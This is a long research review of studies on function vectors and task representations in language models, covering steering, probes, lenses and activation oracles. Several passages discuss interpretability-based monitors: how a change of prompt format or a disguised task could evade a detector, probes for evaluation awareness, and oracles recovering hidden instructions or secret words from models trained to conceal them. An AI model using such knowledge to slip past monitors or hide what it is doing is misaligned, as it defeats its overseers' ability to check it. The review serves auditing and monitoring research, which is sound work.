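A model should answer "Cairo" whether the prompt is a list of countries and their capitals ending in "Egypt" or the instruction "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of prompt produce the same function vector. They used 50 simple tasks and focused on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, in both base and post-trained versions. A much larger model wrote instructions for each task after seeing examples, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

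The recipe for function vectors scores attention heads on example prompts with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues needed text that resembles the instruction and conveys nothing about the task, and they made it in three ways. For the capitals instruction "Country to capital city correlation", the replacements included:

- **Random tokens.** At each position they sampled a token about as probable, according to the model, as the one in the real instruction. One result was "ields Plug AD Allman".
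- **Real text.** They took fragments of Wikipedia with roughly the same length and probability, such as "A major German defensive position".
- **Instructions for other tasks.** They matched these in the same way. One was "English to German dictionary lookup".

The random tokens and the Wikipedia fragments remove any sign of a task, whereas an instruction for another task changes only which task the prompt specifies. The researchers found broadly similar heads with all three baselines, so they averaged the scores.

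The resulting vectors work moderately well. In the best models they raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50%, whereas the post-trained Llama models reached more than 80% when given the instructions themselves. But the vectors from instructions and from examples mostly use different heads. Of the 20 heads in each vector, the two share 7 in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models.

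These overlaps are small but not negligible. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The cutoff at 20 may also exaggerate the difference. The top heads for examples have average effects two to five times as large as those of the top heads for instructions, which suggests that the models spread instructions over more heads. If many heads have similar small effects, chance partly determines which of them make the top 20.

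Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other. Accuracy always fell, but usually less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. They infer that instruction-following uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, and that the reverse is less true. I'm not sure the head scores support this. Instruction heads do have larger effects on example prompts than example heads have on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues point out that this isn't because every head has a larger effect on example prompts, since the median head has a smaller one. But the strongest heads do have larger effects there. Instruction heads have 16–25% of the strongest heads' effect on example prompts, while example heads have 28–50% of the strongest heads' effect on instruction prompts.

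If the two vectors carry different information, injecting both should help, and in three of the four models this worked better than injecting either alone. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, which worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Doubling worked less well when the test prompts were of the opposite kind to those the vector came from, so the other vector probably does contribute something.

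Davidson and colleagues warn that this dependence on presentation will make tasks hard to monitor in realistic prompts, which may mix examples with instructions, involve role-play or deliberately disguise the task. A monitor built from examples might miss the same task when someone asks for it in an instruction. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured steering and the overlap between heads but did not build a detector. They also acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method didn't find.

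*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a candidate for a task representation that different kinds of prompt share. The researchers used the model's output layer to convert each attention head's output into words, then looked for heads whose words describe the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities" on the capitals task, whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average over 17 tasks, examples and instructions shared 73% of such heads. Copying the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt into a prompt with neither, such as "Japan:", recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

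The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of words for the task on at least 10% of prompts. The overlap figure also covers only prompts that the model answered correctly. Still, for simple tasks with obvious names, something in the model does seem to be common to both presentations, even if it accounts for only part of the behaviour. A monitor could look for it if its designers know in advance which words to look for. The 10% cases suggest that the monitor would sometimes be tracking something that contributes little to the behaviour.

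### From open questions to multiple choice

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the examples but changed their format. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended English examples, open-ended French or Spanish examples, and English multiple-choice questions. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

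Function vectors clustered by prompt format instead of by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (a cosine close to 0) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. So the multiple-choice antonym vector is much more similar to the multiple-choice synonym vector than to the open-ended antonym vector.

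The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the chosen word instead of its letter, so the difference between letter and word answers doesn't explain the grouping. A difference in which heads are involved doesn't explain it either, because three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how similar two formats are, since the same head can write very different vectors.

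Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that do represent the relation independently of format. They ran 1,050 prompts and computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. They scored each head by how well these similarities correlated with an ideal pattern, which is 1 when two prompts share a relation and 0 when they don't, regardless of format. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than their sizes. They then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

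Here is the procedure with four prompts, two heads and invented similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Ideal | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open antonym, multiple-choice antonym | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Open synonym, multiple-choice synonym | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Open antonym, open synonym | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Multiple-choice antonym, multiple-choice synonym | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Open antonym, multiple-choice synonym | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
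| Open synonym, multiple-choice antonym | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Head P gives its highest similarities to the two pairs that share a relation, so it scores 0.83, the highest possible score without ties. Head Q gives its highest similarities to pairs that share a format and scores 0, so only P would go into a concept vector.

This procedure doesn't check whether a head affects the model's answer. It also selects almost entirely different heads from those in function vectors, and in all four models the two methods' top five heads had none in common. Some of the concept vectors' stability comes from the procedure itself, which favors independence from the same three formats that the researchers later compared, so steering is a more independent test.

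For that test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without steering, the model usually translates the query. Steering was meant to make it return to the first relation. After antonym examples and the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability from antonym vectors, in percentage points.

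| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French examples made the model more likely to produce the beginnings of French antonyms (presumably "sucré" and "doux"). The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made it open a bracket, as if it were about to choose an option. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely in every case.

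This is a single query, and the researchers had tuned the strength and the number of heads on antonyms. The other relations show a similar but less clear trade-off. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Concept vectors also don't seem to be tied to English words. When the prompt was in Spanish, a concept vector from English antonyms favoured the Spanish antonym.

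Concept vectors did almost nothing on a bare query, which is a serious weakness. They could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but couldn't introduce one. When the researchers transplanted head outputs from one format into another to see which heads restored the right answer, they again found some of the function-vector heads but none of the concept-vector heads.

This weakness matters less for a monitor, which only has to read activations. The concept vector is clearly the better of the two vectors for recognising a task across formats, but a positive reading would be hard to interpret. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation while other heads carry it out, in which case the monitor might respond to a text about antonyms that doesn't ask for any. They also suggest that the concept heads may be a backup that normally has no effect, in which case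 the monitor would be reading a pattern that the model's answer doesn't depend on.

### Eight wordings of the same request

The changes in Nadaf's study are much smaller. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight templates in natural, symbolic, question and formal styles. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf took vectors from one template and injected them into another, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

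These are some of the accuracies for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Capitals | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Averaged over the tasks where steering worked at all, changing the template lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Translation into Spanish had the largest loss. Vectors transferred between styles about as well as within them. Accuracy depended far more on which template a vector came from than on whether the template was changed. On their own templates, the eight antonym vectors ranged from 10% to 92% accuracy, and a vector's accuracy on its own template strongly predicted its accuracy on others, with correlations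 of 0.80 to 0.93. Testing a vector on its own template first is therefore a useful guide to how well it will work elsewhere.

I think Nadaf goes too far in concluding that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style. Every template names its task, so the prompt already specifies what to do. The vector might only make the model answer directly, in one word, as the examples did. Even the capitals result fits this explanation, because a base model may well continue "The capital of Kenya is" with "a large city". Injecting the plurals vector into antonym prompts would help settle this. If it raised accuracy as much as the antonyms vector does, it would be conveying a style of answer rather than a task.

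The study also shows less about monitoring than about steering. Nadaf's subtraction contrasts prompts that contain examples with bare prompts in the same template. A detector based on the resulting vector would be detecting the examples, so it would tend to classify "The opposite of hot is" as a prompt without the task, even though that prompt asks for an antonym.

### Similar vectors don't predict successful transfer

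Nadaf found that the similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicts whether the templates can exchange them, so comparing vectors cannot replace behavioural tests. Over all the pairs in a model, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13. The task a pair belonged to explained 40–58% of the variation in accuracy on its own, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

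In an earlier study of three tasks, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.57, which would mean that more similar vectors transfer *worse*. Steering worked on only one of those tasks, and the negative correlation came from pooling it with the other two. Pooling is still misleading in Mistral's post-trained model, where the overall correlation is −0.19 but the average correlation within a task is +0.14. The hardest tasks can have very similar vectors, which lowers the overall correlation. For example, the eight templates for spelling a word backwards produced the most consistent vectors of any task, yet average accuracy with them was only about 13%, so consistency between prompts is not evidence that a vector works.

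### How nearly orthogonal vectors can do the same job

Much of the apparent conflict between Opiełka and colleagues' results and Nadaf's comes from how much the prompt changed. All of Nadaf's templates name the task and leave a gap for the answer word. A multiple-choice question makes the model compare the options and select one, which is a different computation even if the relation is the same. The form of the answer may also matter a good deal by itself. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) transplanted activations between prompts for the same operation and found no transfer between answers like "CAT" and "CAT.", or between "5" and "five". Their experiments were small, so this is only suggestive.

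The vectors are also built differently. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation on a bare prompt is $p$, which reflects the wording of the template, and that examples add a task component $t$ and some other effects $e$. Nadaf's subtraction gives

$$(p + t + e) - p = t + e$$

and the wording cancels. Davidson's and Opiełka's groups add up head outputs and subtract nothing, so whatever those heads write about the format stays in the vector. Real activations don't separate this neatly, but the subtraction should still make vectors from different templates more alike.

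Other work supports the view that how much a vector changes with the prompt depends on how it was built. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), vectors for 1,036 concepts were built differently and kept average cosine similarities of about 0.90 to 0.98 across prompt formats in three models. Most of the remaining change was a shift common to all the concepts, which suggests that researchers might be able to estimate a format's effect and remove it.

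A low cosine similarity can also conceal a shared component. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a task component $t$ of length 1 and a format component $f$ of length 3, all at right angles to one another. The antonym vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts share $t$ and nothing else, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{|t|^2}{|t|^2 + |f|^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 9} = 0.1$$

The antonym and synonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts share only $f$, so their similarity is 0.9. These invented numbers roughly match the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, even though each vector in the example contains its full task component.

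Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared abstract representation should produce cosine similarity, so near-orthogonality is evidence against one. The example shows that a shared representation could exist but be small relative to the rest of each vector. The paper's own transplants also suggest this, though the transfer was much stronger in one direction. Transplanting a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points. The largest effect in the other direction was 2 points.

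Steering vectors for broader behaviours can also point in different directions yet have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from the same data with different prompt types, although the vectors steered about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) explains some of the low values by where the prompts end. Some end just before the answer and others just after it, and the model computes different things at those two points.

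The choice of settings probably also makes the findings appear to conflict more. Nadaf searched for the best layer and strength, which can make a vector work even if it would do badly at a fixed setting. Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads once for each model, using antonyms. A developer who knows the likely wordings in advance can steer with a search like Nadaf's, but a monitor has to use one setting on unseen prompts.

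### A detector for a task in any format

The same invented components show why format is a bigger problem for reading than for steering. Suppose that a monitor uses the open-ended antonym vector as its probe and scores each prompt's activation by the dot product with it. The scores are:

- open-ended antonyms: 1 + 9 = 10
- open-ended synonyms: 9
- multiple-choice antonyms: 1
- multiple-choice synonyms: 0

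A threshold of 9.5 classifies every open-ended prompt correctly but misses every multiple-choice antonym question. Lowering it to 0.5 catches those questions but also flags every open-ended synonym prompt. The task changes the score by 1 and the format changes it by 9, so no single threshold works for both formats. If the probe were $t$ alone, antonyms would score 1 and synonyms 0 in either format.

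To isolate $t$, the designers could build the probe from many formats, so that the format components partly cancel, or choose heads for their stability, as Opiełka and colleagues did. They would then have to test the probe on a format they had left out, because a probe can always fail on a new format. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that the formats should include written instructions. Anyone trying to evade the monitor will look for a format that the designers didn't include.

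Probes that detect whether a model recognises a test have the same problem, often in a worse form. They usually learn to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, so the prompt's purpose and format change together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by pairing each purpose (testing or real use) with each format (benchmark or casual). How much format matters may depend on the model, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on format to recognise a test. A probe that has learned only to spot multiple-choice questions could therefore look quite accurate on a small model but miss what a larger one is responding to.

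## Whether the task can be read from the vector

If a vector makes a model name capitals, an auditor might expect to find something about capitals in the vector or in the activations it came from. That could be the answer the model is about to give ("Nairobi"), words related to the task, or the name of the task. Most of the detailed evidence is about the answer, but an auditor usually needs to know the task.

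### The logit lens

A model makes its prediction by passing the last layer's activation through an output layer. This rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same output layer to an activation from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\hat y_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Each number in $\hat y_\ell$ is the score of one token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rescaled activation is (1, 2, 0), and that the columns for "Nairobi" and "large" are (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1). The lens then ranks "Nairobi" higher, with a score of 4 against 2 for "large". The lens has no training of its own, so it can't have learned the capitals itself. But earlier layers may store information in a form that the output layer can't use.

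Nadaf applied the lens at every layer to bare prompts, without injecting anything. A reading was correct if the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest scores. A task counted as decodable if more than 10% of readings were correct at the best layer, and as steerable if more than 10% of answers were correct with a vector. The 12 tasks and six models give 72 cases:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
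|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find answers that the lens could decode but steering couldn't produce, and concluded that the opposite was the real pattern.

The most striking case is capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy was 8% on bare prompts, 84% with five examples, and 88% with a vector injected at layer 4. The 88% is for the best of the eight templates and is well above the average reported earlier. The lens found under 1% of the capitals in the first 20 layers and at most 5.6%, at layer 32. Nadaf infers that the vector is an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than something pushing the model directly towards an answer.

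This comparison is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Layer 32 is the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction. The 5.6% therefore mostly confirms that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital, which the 8% accuracy had already shown. The vector makes the model do something it wasn't otherwise doing, so there is no particular reason to expect the answer to be present before the vector is added.

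Reading the activations after the injection is more informative. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, injecting the vector for object colours raised the lens reading from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals in Llama, the reading did not exceed 7.8% at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors add answer-related information to Mistral's activations but redirect the computation in Llama and Gemma.

The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with successful steering, because if a model is about to write "Nairobi", the lens must show "Nairobi" at the last layer. Nadaf's steering test accepts the answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, so perhaps the model usually wrote something else first. The lens test may also have checked for the wrong token. On the task of naming a word's first letter, it checked for "A" without a leading space, but a model continuing "The first letter of apple is" would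 normally produce " A", which is a different token. Three of the ten cases that were steerable but not decodable come from this task.

The counts also need care. The table above has ten steerable-but-not-decodable cases, but the tuned-lens test described below starts from 14, and Nadaf's abstract gives "1 of 14" and "5 of 10" in the same sentence. The paper defines steerability by average accuracy over the eight templates, yet the ten cases include one, naming an object's category in base Llama, where the average was only 8.5%. Applying the stated definition to the published accuracies gives nine cases that are steerable but not decodable and eight that are decodable but not steerable. Three of those eight involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence, for which the lens only had to tell positive from negative, and excluding them leaves five.

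The paper also claims that steering does at least as well as the lens for every task on every model. Its results contradict this in 12 of the 72 cases, six of them on sentiment. Steering and reading do differ in how well they work, but the evidence that steering usually works better is much weaker than the headline suggests.

### A tuned lens and a trained probe

The logit lens could fail because a middle layer arranges its numbers differently from the last one. A tuned lens tries to correct for this before applying the output layer. Nadaf's version multiplies each number in the activation by its own factor and adds its own offset:

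$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

Training adjusts $\delta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the corrected activation is as close as possible to the last layer's activation on the same prompt. It does not use the right answers.

This fixed one of the 14 cases, but only barely. The result for first letters in Llama's instruction-tuned model rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. Nadaf argues that such a restricted correction makes the remaining failures stronger evidence that the information is absent. I think it makes them weaker evidence, because stretching and shifting each number separately can't undo a rotation, which mixes the numbers. This lens could therefore miss information that a more flexible one would find.

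A trained probe is more flexible. Nadaf trains a small two-layer neural network to predict the answer from activations on bare prompts. The training set contains 80% of the inputs and the rest are used for testing, so the probe must predict capitals for countries that were not in its training data.

A flexible probe may succeed because of what it learns in training rather than what the activations contain, so Nadaf used a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The control is an identical probe trained on the same activations with the answers shuffled, so that Kenya, for example, might be paired with "Lima" in every template. This probe can still learn which answers are common, but the activations no longer help it match answers to countries. Nadaf counts an answer as decodable only if the real probe gets at least 10% right and beats the control by at least five percentage points.

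The probe recovered the answer in the first five of these ten cases:

| Task and model | Best steering | Logit lens | Probe | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Category, Llama base | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Capital, Llama base | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Capital, Mistral instruct | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
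| First letter, Llama base | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Colour, Llama base | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Colour, Gemma instruct | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Colour, Mistral instruct | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |

On the colour task, the probe scores very well, but the control scores even higher. The task has only about eight possible colours and the probe gets ten guesses, so it can succeed by listing every colour. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted colours as decodable in all six models.

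However, the same problem means this test couldn't have detected colour information even if it was there. In base Gemma, the logit lens found the right colour 73% of the time, yet the probe failed to beat its control. We can therefore learn very little from the three colour cases, although Nadaf counts them among five that are "invisible to every decoder we tried".

The probe has a different problem when nearly every answer is unique, because it learns which tokens to output from its training examples. It will rarely produce "Nairobi" unless a training answer begins with the same token. This probably explains why it got 0% on past tenses in base Mistral, where the logit lens got 100%. For the same reason, the synonym failure tells us little about whether the vector contains the task. First letters in base Llama are the best remaining candidate for information missing from the vector, and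 the vector itself reached only 46% on that task.

The successes also vary in strength. The first-letter result in Gemma is convincing, because the probe beat its control by 57 points. The capitals result in Llama is stranger, because the probe did best at layer 2, before the model has done much processing. Nadaf tested it on fewer than 20 unseen countries and picked the best of 16 layers, so the result needs repeating on more data.

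### Words decoded from the vector itself

A researcher can also put the vector through the output layer instead of an activation. Todd and colleagues did this with their function vectors from GPT-J. They then built new vectors that gave the same scores to the top 100 words, and tested whether these still made the model perform the task.

| Task | Some of the top words | Accuracy with the vector | Accuracy when rebuilt from 100 words |
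|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| English to French | meaningless fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% |

Someone who saw only the top words could make a good guess at several of these tasks, but those words lack most of the information that makes the vector work. When Todd and colleagues matched the scores of all 50,000 tokens, accuracy recovered to 39.6% for antonyms and 42.0% for French. Much of the useful information in those vectors was therefore in the scores of words far down the list, which a reader is unlikely to check.

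Dong and colleagues offer an explanation for the readable words. If a task vector is a blend of the demonstrations, part of it is a blend of their answers, and the output layer will turn that part into words of the same type as the answers. On this account, "Moscow, Bangkok, Paris" reflects the answers and is only weak evidence of the rule, because the same list would fit a task that asks for a country's largest city.

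Nadaf's vectors were much less readable. Even those with over 90% steering accuracy gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task, and the tuned lens barely helped. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, since it mostly gave single characters. The two studies used different models and extracted their vectors differently, and Dong and colleagues note that readable words are particularly common in GPT-J. A coherent list of tokens is a useful clue to the task, but a vector can steer well even when its list is incoherent.

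### Identifying which task is active

A simpler approach is to train a classifier to identify the task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell 14 tasks apart from a single activation in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts listed examples in a question-and-answer format, and they read the activations at tokens that every task shares, such as "Q", "A" and the colons.

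Once the prompt contained a complete example, the classifiers were almost perfect at nearly all of these tokens. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers kept only tasks with a shared vocabulary, so the classifiers weren't just recognising words typical of one task. But copying the activations into bare prompts usually made the model perform the task only when the activations came from the colon just before the answer.

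Li and colleagues' result is the opposite of Nadaf's main pattern, but the two are compatible because they concern different information. Nadaf looked for the answer ("Nairobi") on prompts without examples, while Li and colleagues looked for the task ("this is the capitals task") on prompts full of examples. Identifying the task is closer to what an auditor wants, and it also seems much easier, at least under these conditions.

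However, the test conditions were favourable, because the classifiers could choose only among tasks they had trained on and the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts. The results therefore don't show how accurate the classifiers would be on an unfamiliar task, or on a familiar one in a new format. The previous section's results on multiple-choice questions suggest that a change of format could greatly reduce accuracy.

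Perfect accuracy can also come from a flaw in the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that identified with perfect accuracy whether Qwen3-14B was working on a problem of deduction, induction or abduction (inference to the best explanation). After the researchers removed information about each problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance, at 33.5%.

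They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But all the problems of each type came from a single benchmark, so removing information about the source also removes information about the type, and any probe would have fallen to chance. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy wasn't evidence of different reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model represents all three types in the same way. Testing this would require problems of every type in every format.

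A model may not act on information that a classifier can correctly read from its activations. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), classifiers identified the category of a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, from the models' activations with an average accuracy of 97.8%, against a chance level of 21%. Yet safety instructions hardly changed the overall arrangement of those activations. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the instructions, because the measure could miss a small change with a large effect on behaviour.

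### Asking another model what an activation means

A classifier needs a list of tasks in advance, a requirement that activation oracles are meant to avoid. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The researchers run the model under study on a prompt and copy some of its activations. They then write a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", put placeholder tokens before it, and add the copied activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

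The oracles learned from about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, classifying text and predicting nearby words. They also succeeded on seven classification datasets left out of training, where untrained models were near chance. The questions in those datasets concern features such as a text's topic or language, so the results show that an oracle can answer new questions, but not that it can name an unfamiliar task.

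The test closest to naming an unfamiliar task used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another test, on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. These improvements are notable because the oracle had never trained on activations from such models. Still, an auditor relying on it would miss about two-fifths of the hidden instructions and most of the secret words.

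Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it doesn't express doubt because it wasn't trained to. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from several layers. These changes reduced invented details and vague answers, but the oracles still made things up frequently.

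Bauer and colleagues also describe a problem they call text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the words around an activation and answers from those words, as any reader of the prompt could. For example, an oracle's answer that a model is translating into French may be based only on nearby French words, in which case an auditor who already has the prompt learns nothing from it.

They found that the original oracle was only 50% accurate on a test of whether a model was flattering its user, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But its relative preference for "Yes" still separated flattering from non-flattering cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Answers were also more reliable when repeated attempts agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time in their setup, compared with 94.3% when at least eight of ten answers agreed. Only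 19.4% of cases met this threshold.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which need no questions. One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training the two together to make the reconstruction accurate rewards descriptions that preserve information, but a description can contain false statements and still help the second copy. The paper also reports that the original autoencoders' rate of false claims about the text didn't fall with training.

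In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims and let the autoencoders use several layers and positions. They also found that long training could worsen performance on some auditing tests. A better reconstruction score is therefore not enough reason to trust the descriptions.

### What a reading lets an auditor infer

When a reading fails, the task may be absent, but the reader may also have looked at the wrong layer or token, searched for the answer instead of the task, or used a badly placed threshold. If the reader is an oracle, it may also be unable to put the task into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes this ability from the presence of a concept in the activation. An auditor who gets no reading should first plant the same task in similar prompts and check that the reader finds it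 there.

A successful reading is better evidence that the activations contain something related to the task. The auditor still has to rule out prompt format as the explanation, using matched prompts that differ only in the task, and check by intervention that the model uses the information.

Error rates determine how informative a positive or negative reading is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden task is active in 100 of 1,000 prompts, and that a reader detects it in 60 of them but also falsely detects it in 45 of the other 900. A positive reading is then right 57% of the time. A negative reading lowers the chance that the task is active from 10% to about 4%, which is useful but does not rule the task out.

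An auditor can estimate these rates by planting tasks, but this is much harder to do with beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. Researchers can't put that belief into a model as simply as they can put a capitals task into a prompt.

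## Side effects, and whether the effect belongs to the intended task

Most steering results so far are averages over many inputs, and an average can improve while the vector makes some answers worse. Suppose a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on three others. The average score rises by 1.1, even though the vector lowered the score on 30% of the questions.

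### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such reversals are common with ordinary steering vectors. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions about traits such as willingness to accept correction. To build a vector, they appended the answer that shows the trait to one copy of each question and the other answer to a second copy, then averaged the difference between the two activations. This method is called contrastive activation addition.

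They then injected the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's score for the answer that matches the trait minus its score for the other answer. If this difference falls as the strength increases, the vector is having the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions.

The answer format explains some of this. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the trait, so the vectors shouldn't have favoured "A" or "B". The models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had one particular letter, and that letter varied by dataset. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't eliminate the letter bias.

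The vectors also carried over better to a new prompt when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward because developers mostly want vectors for behaviours that a model doesn't already show.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested the same kind of vector on 36 datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat to find what predicts the reversals. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be.

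A task vector will probably steer less reliably if the individual differences averaged to make it don't agree well with their average, though this is only one factor. With invented numbers, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so a single vector describes this second pair badly.

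The other is how well the vector's direction separates activations with the trait from activations without it. Braun projected both groups onto that direction and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are each group's mean and variance. Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

A developer can compute both measures before steering, so they are useful warnings, but improving them doesn't necessarily improve the vector. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered only about as well as before. With every type of prompt, at least 29% of questions moved the wrong way. Perhaps the differences agreed mainly because every pair now contained the same added text.

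Function vectors look much safer by comparison. Across Nadaf's tasks and six models, average accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model in at most 1% of cases, and the average gain was 25 to 41 percentage points. But as Nadaf acknowledges, these averages could hide reversals too. On antonyms in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector raised accuracy from 46% to 73.8%. That gain is consistent with the vector spoiling no correct answers, but also with it spoiling 26% of all answers and correcting the 54% that had been wrong.

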